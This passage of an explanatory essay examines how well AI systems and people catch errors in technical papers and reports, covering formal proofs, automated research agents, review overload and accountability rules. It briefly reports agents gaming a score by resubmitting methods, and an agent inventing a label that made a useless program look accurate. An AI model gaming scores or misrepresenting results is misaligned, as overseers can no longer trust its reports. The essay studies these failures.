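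### False alarms

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The systems that found more errors also tended to make more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers in its best run, or about 51 per paper. Some comments that didn't match a planted error may have identified real faults in the original papers, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, then used it again to remove false alarms. The researchers examined 316 flags from 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure the detection rate, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that team members had co-written. The checker found 60% overall, ranging from 66.7% of errors in formulas to 53.8% of wrong cross-references, such as a pointer to the wrong table.

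Across 2,500 papers, the checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. If its 83.2% precision and 60% recall held for all of them, the average paper would contain about 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 objective mistakes. This estimate is rough because the planted errors used to measure recall may not resemble real ones, and the team measured precision only in papers with at least one potentially serious flag. Most of the mistakes were minor. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as serious and the human reviewers marked 86, with 62 marked by both.

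Authors should be especially careful with flags on mathematics. Zubeldia and colleagues classified 30% of these as false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags on general issues. However, they judged the mathematics flags with Skepthical's own mathematics module, so the percentages depend on that module's reliability. A false flag can waste an author's time, and an author who trusts it may replace a correct formula with a wrong one.

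### Real mistakes are harder to find

High detection rates on planted errors may not carry over to real ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a reviewing system on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. For more than 70% of the planted contradictions that affected a paper's main claims, at least one of four generated reviews identified the error. When the researchers tried the system on papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv because of a mistake, its reviews identified the exact mistake in 16% of cases and raised a similar concern in 26%.

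The two tests aren't directly comparable. The system was designed for machine-learning papers, while most of the withdrawn papers came from theoretical mathematics and physics. Some withdrawal notices were also so vague that it was hard to tell whether a review had found the same mistake. A model wrote the planted contradictions, and human raters found that 34% of a sample didn't fit smoothly with the sentences around them.

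More generally, detection rates for planted errors probably overstate how often checks catch real ones. Someone who plants an error usually changes one passage, so the rest of the paper contradicts it. An author who makes a real mistake believes it, and the whole paper may be consistent with it. The steel rule in the bracket note is an error of this kind, since nothing else in the note conflicts with it.

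### What two checks catch together

Suppose a person catches 60% of the errors in a report and software catches 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the errors, or 6 in a report with 50. If the software catches everything the person catches, the person adds nothing and 30% of the errors remain, or 15 of the 50. If each catches everything the other misses, no errors remain.

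For cases in between, let m₁ and m₂ be the shares that the two checks miss and r the correlation between their misses:

share that escapes = m₁m₂ + r · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

With these rates, the person and the program both miss a share of errors equal to about 0.12 + 0.22r, where r is the correlation between their misses. Zubeldia and colleagues compared six reviewing systems or groups of systems and found correlations between 0.2 and 0.54. If the correlation between a person and a program were in that range, both would miss 16 to 24% of the errors.

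People and models may overlap less than that. Nguyen and colleagues compared human reviews of 70 conference papers with comments from three AI systems. On average, about 7 paragraphs per paper drew comments from both people and the AI systems, 9 from people only and 15 from the AI systems only. People wrote only 39% of the comments but 80% of those on novelty and other matters concerning the whole paper. This suggests that people and models complement each other, but a comment doesn't necessarily identify an error.

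The calculation also assumes that the person checks just as carefully after seeing the software's report. If a clean report leads the person to relax and catch only 30% of the errors, 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of them escape both checks, even when the misses are independent. Having the person review the draft before seeing the report avoids this.

### Why models miss the same errors

Adding models helps less than it would if they missed errors independently of each other. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same reviewing tool with six models from different companies, and each found between 33.0% and 71.6% of the planted errors. If their misses had been independent, about 0.7% of the errors would have escaped all six, but 16.7% did.

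Shared training data is one likely reason. If most of the text that two models learned from applies the steel rule without mentioning aluminium, both will treat the rule as normal. Zubeldia's citation test supports this explanation. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, working from memory with the detailed instructions, together found 16.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning. All three did worse in astrophysics, so their knowledge was weak in the same field. Only about a quarter of the difference came from the machine-learning errors being easier to spot with general knowledge of the field.

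But models can also miss the same errors because some errors are hard for any reader to spot, or because the planted change wasn't really an error. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted changes by hand and found that 33 were clearly errors, 2 were not and 5 were ambiguous.

Agreement between models is weak evidence for the same reason. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) tried three ways of working with Claude Opus 4.8 on a problem in economic theory. Two separate runs arrived at the same formula, which Koren treats as a reason to trust it more. But Claude proposed the mathematics in both runs, so a misconception in the model could also have produced the agreement. Having a second model, OpenAI's Codex, try to refute Claude's claims was more useful and exposed three false ones. This was a single example, and Koren warns that the remaining mathematics is unverified.

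Changing the checking method may catch more errors than adding another check of the same kind. In astrophysics, the citation and numerical errors that Skepthical found were almost uncorrelated with those that Claude Code found with detailed instructions (r ≈ 0.04), even though both used Claude Opus 4.7. Skepthical read the cited papers, while Claude Code relied on memory and its own scripts. By contrast, when Litvak ran the same models three times on the same papers, the repeats found no additional errors.

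### What a proof assistant certifies

In formal verification, a person or a model writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved, so the check doesn't depend on a model's judgement of whether the proof is right. The kernel will reject a proof if, for example, a wrong sign breaks the argument. If it accepts the proof, and the code adds no assumptions of its own, the formal statement is true given the definitions, however long the proof is and however unreliable its author.

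The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a model mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd number". Lean will accept a very short proof, because any even number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1, which are both odd. The proof is valid but isn't about primes. To catch this, a mathematician has to read the definitions and the statement, which is usually far less work than checking the whole proof.

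The same limitation applies to technical claims about the world. Lean could verify that a bracket stressed to 120 MPa lasts indefinitely if its alloy has an endurance limit of 145 MPa, but fatigue tests would have to establish that endurance limit. Numerical checks have the same limitation unless they compare a result with independently known values, as Padhi did.

A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.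 Even so, a mathematician who builds on the written argument can't assume Lean has checked it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some results without one could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had been formalised. All ten results in a smaller release in August 2026 had formal proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

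A day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others to repair proofs and correct claims. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company said its own audit had found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error. The three withdrawals don't establish an error rate for the 722 manuscripts, because nobody could have checked them all in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

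Alex Townsend of Cornell University argued that OpenAI should have released the formally verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). That would have spared other mathematicians much of the search for errors, but they would still have had to decide which results were new and worth knowing. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant.

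## Where human oversight remains necessary

People who call human oversight necessary may mean that a text would be less accurate without it, that someone has to answer for the text, or that a rule requires it. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid without anyone reading it, but OpenAI still had to answer for the three manuscripts it withdrew, and a journal that published one of the others would want a named author.

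Claims that human oversight is necessary for legal compliance, accountability or accuracy need different kinds of support. A law that requires a reviewer does not show that the reviewer catches errors, and a company can be liable for a report that nobody there has read. Experiments can test only the claim about accuracy.

### Whether a person makes the text more accurate

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 paper by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining the two tended to reduce accuracy when the task was to decide between options, and to improve the result when the task was to create something. It also tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when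 the AI was better.

Suppose a reviewer judges 80% of a report's claims correctly, a model judges 90% correctly, and the two together manage 86%. Together they are more accurate than the reviewer alone but less accurate than the model alone. A person adds accuracy only by having knowledge the model lacks and recognising when to overrule it. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and models have since overtaken people on many tasks, so newer tests are more informative.

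### Research without a score to aim for

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other asked for a detector that warns when a model for tabular data meets data unlike what it has seen before. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, graphics processors, access to the open web and $3,000 for model use. They couldn't look up the papers' answers because nobody had published them. Researchers who had written those papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

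Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents did all the engineering, except for one bug in the agent software that the researchers had to fix. They surveyed the literature, repaired failing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. The graders still rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but the agents responded poorly when early tests failed. On the detector question, the agent considered six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Small tests of six approaches are not enough to support such a general claim.

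Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, a possible bias they disclose. A second run of the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, had many of the same faults, so the first agent software probably doesn't explain them. Kirgis and colleagues had not yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

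### Research with a score to aim for

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Opus 4.8 ten scored research problems, each a fault in small language models, such as sycophancy, deception or claims that a source doesn't support. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and checked the score.

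For all ten faults, the top-ranked method improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. But the agents didn't necessarily cure the faults. In comparison runs on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed 23 to 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours developing an idea for the same tests. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the researchers' best idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which develops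 Claude.

The agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. Expert knowledge may still matter, since every run began with a survey of published research. When Chen and colleagues removed that survey from a single sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. The agents also relied heavily on the dominant literature, and 98% of their proposals for sycophancy used the same basic technique.

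### Where people still add most

People chose the question in both experiments, so neither shows how well a model would choose one. The choice also depends on what someone wants to know. A model can suggest that the designer consider weight as well as fatigue, but it can't learn from the literature whether this customer would accept a heavier bracket.

Much of the difference between the two results probably comes from how carefully people had prepared the measure of success. For each fault, Chen and colleagues picked three to five tests and calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each:

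share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 0.6, but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by ignoring one of the tests. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. These precautions mattered because improvements didn't generalise when agents aimed at a single test. Even with these precautions, monitoring software flagged 39 of 1,601 proposals as cheating, mostly for resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

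In the hiring task with the missing column, nobody had prepared a valid measure, and the agent invented a label that made a useless program look accurate. This is a strong reason to have an expert judge whether a measure captures what it is supposed to, preferably before the work starts. An expert may still miss the problem, as did most of the experts in that study who trained a model.

AI systems can notice a serious problem and still misjudge how much it matters. In the detector project, a reviewing model pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't rule out others, which was also Nguyen's main objection. But the model's reviews listed fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them as similarly important, adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. An expert with the same list could have picked out the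 fatal objection. It is unclear how good the reviewing model was, because it recommended rejecting every draft and both papers were bad.

The agents also misjudged when to stop. Both Opus agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own reviews still recommended rejection. The GPT-5.6 agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing. Padhi had to decide when Claude had exhausted an approach. A simple rule can replace this judgement when progress can be scored reliably. Chen's runs, for example, ended after 48 hours or when the score stopped rising.

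The case for human oversight is weaker for omissions. Software often misses them, but all 20 participants who read the notebook that never stated its result also missed that omission. In *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, Gren and Dobslaw (2026) report from experience with company AI systems that experts consistently notice missing caveats and glossed-over ambiguities, for example in answers about financial regulation, but they give no measurements. An expert may help most by listing in advance what the text should contain.

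It is also hard to tell whether an expert has judged such matters correctly, even when that expert is the best judge available. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI safety research could convince both people and AI agents while containing a critical error that neither has noticed. The paper argues for this possibility rather than demonstrating it experimentally, but the concern applies to any work without an external check.

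### When output doubles and reviewers' hours don't

Experts can add accuracy only if they have time to check the AI's output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

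Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. AI doesn't explain all of the increase. He et al.'s main estimate, which removes the effect of company-wide changes, is that AI increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46. Some other methods gave smaller and less certain results.

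The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

By these figures, the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21 / 39), only slightly more than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer commented on roughly as many pull requests as before. Reviewers mostly handled the extra load by approving changes without comment, and left other changes to software.

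Even so, developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. This is evidence that humans don't need to review every change, at least at this company. The missing human reviews might have caught few serious errors, or the automated reviews may have caught those errors instead. But reversals and quick fixes reveal only the faults that surface soon, and code that is hard to maintain can take years to cause trouble. Errors in a technical report can stay hidden even longer because a report is not run as code is, so the designer may not learn that the bracket note was wrong until the bracket cracks.

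Reviewers are also stretched in open-source software. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without an explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Each contribution can therefore take more work to review while the number of contributions is also rising.

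Naito expresses the limit as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items submitted, L the time needed to review one properly, and C the time reviewers have. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers must either skip some items or spend less time on each. If p is the chance that an item contains an error and d the chance that a reviewer detects it, then

errors caught = V × p × d

errors missed = V × p × (1 − d)

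Suppose a department writes 100 reports a month, 20% of them contain an error, and spending an hour reviewing each report catches 60% of those errors. Reviewers catch 12 errors and miss 8. Output doubles to 200 reports, but the reviewers still have only 100 hours. If they spend half an hour on each report and catch 40% of the errors, they catch 16 and miss 24. The number of missed errors has tripled, but a manager who sees only the caught errors might think review has improved. If the reviewers instead spend an hour on each report and leave half the reports unread, they miss 28 errors.

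To bring the missed errors back down to 8 with half an hour per report, a better model would have to cut the share of faulty reports from 20% to below 7%.

### Who answers for the text

A model has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages, so a person or an organisation has to be responsible. Better models won't change this. Even if a model's fatigue notes were right 99.99% of the time, the owner of a machine that broke would still want to know whom to hold responsible.

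Taking responsibility for a text doesn't always require reading it. A manufacturer is responsible for bolts it hasn't inspected individually, so it tests samples, recalls bad batches and buys insurance. A company could take responsibility for routine reports written by a model in much the same way. This works less well when an error could injure someone, because compensation doesn't undo the injury.

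Organisations can also assign responsibility to someone who has no real control. Naito cites Madeleine Elish's term for such a person, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. An engineer who has to sign 40 model-written notes a day is in this position. The engineer can be blamed for errors, but the signature makes the notes safer only if the engineer has time to check them and the authority to refuse to sign.

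### What the rules demand

arXiv holds authors responsible for everything they submit, including text a model wrote. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced stricter penalties in May 2026. In his statement, quoted by FlowingData (2026), authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. After the ban, a reputable venue has to accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

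CERN Courier (2026) reports that such evidence includes invented references and comments the model left for the author, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. According to TechSpot, moderators must verify the evidence first, and authors can appeal before the ban takes effect.

arXiv's rule punishes visible signs of carelessness, so moderators can apply it without judging the science. But an author could still comply by looking up the references and deleting the leftover comments, without checking the argument. A careful author could also break the rule by accident if a model added a false reference during a late edit. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv may be unable to police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

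The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells journals not to list chatbots as authors because a chatbot can't be responsible for a work's accuracy. It also asks authors to disclose how they used AI. The machine-learning conference ICLR made authors responsible for their 2026 submissions and reviewers responsible for their reviews, whether or not a model had helped.

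Authors can't assume that reviewers will catch what they missed. NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. And when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls for people who can monitor high-risk AI systems and detect and address anomalies. Naito objects that such mandates don't explain how reviewers can keep up as the volume of material grows.

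### Limiting the flow instead of judging the content

Naito argues that oversight can't rely on judging content in peer review, patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit. People don't have time to judge every submission, and if a model does it, someone still has to verify the model's judgement. Naito therefore proposes controlling how much material reaches reviewers, which requires only counting.

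If the reviewing load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). Halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the time left before overload. Limits on submissions per person target the growth rate, and Naito reports that arXiv introduced a limit of two a month in 2026. Naito would also cap reviewers' total hours and make people wait in person to submit unusually long or numerous documents.

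But limiting the number of submissions doesn't identify errors. Reviewers must still judge any false paper within the allowance, and productive, honest researchers have to wait along with careless ones. Naito acknowledges that waiting in person is harder for people who have disabilities or live far from an office. The evidence is also theoretical. In a simulation with assumed inputs, the full design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. Most of that advantage disappeared if submitters learned to get around the scoring within about six years. Naito presents the design as a way to gain time.

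Naito's dilemma also doesn't apply to some content checks. Looking up a reference or running a proof through Lean doesn't rely on a model's assessment and takes little of a reviewer's time. Naito excludes fields where mechanical checks can establish correctness, but most technical documents mix claims that software can verify with claims that it can't.

Gren and Dobslaw would still have experts judge content, but would move much of that work earlier. In their framework, experts write the specification and the tests before a system goes into use, and turn every fault that users find into a new test. This suits documents that a company produces repeatedly. An engineer can write one test for the steel rule and apply it to every later fatigue note. The approach helps less with a research paper, because many of the possible mistakes are specific to that paper. It also needs experts with the time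 and technical skill to maintain the tests. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, experts reported that repetitive tasks tired them.

An author can limit the amount of AI-generated text without an institution's help by deciding how much to check before deciding how much to generate. Someone who has ten free hours and needs two hours to check each report should ask for five reports, even if the model could write fifty.

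### Which checks need a person

The table rates common tasks by how much work they take to check and how much harm an error could do. The ratings are rough judgements for typical documents. A false reference can do far more harm in a court filing than in an internal memo.

| Task | Cost of checking | Cost of an error | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing ideas for internal discussion | Low | Low | Discard the bad ones during the discussion |
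| Summarising background reading for oneself | Medium | Low | Return to the source before relying on a claim |
| Polishing the wording of a finished text | Low | Low, unless a limiting word disappears | Compare the two versions |
| Compiling a reference list | Low | Medium | Run a lookup after the last edit and resolve the flags |
| Stating a value that affects safety | Low | High | Look it up every time |
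| Using a formally verified proof | Low | High | Read the definitions and the statement |
| Citing a source for a central claim | Medium | High | Open the source and read the passage |
| Choosing a measure or a stand-in label | High | High, because every result depends on it | Decide before the model starts work |
| Covering everything the reader needs | High | High | List the expected contents before reading the draft |
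| Drawing a conclusion from mixed evidence | High | High | Have a second expert judge it independently, or state it as a conjecture |
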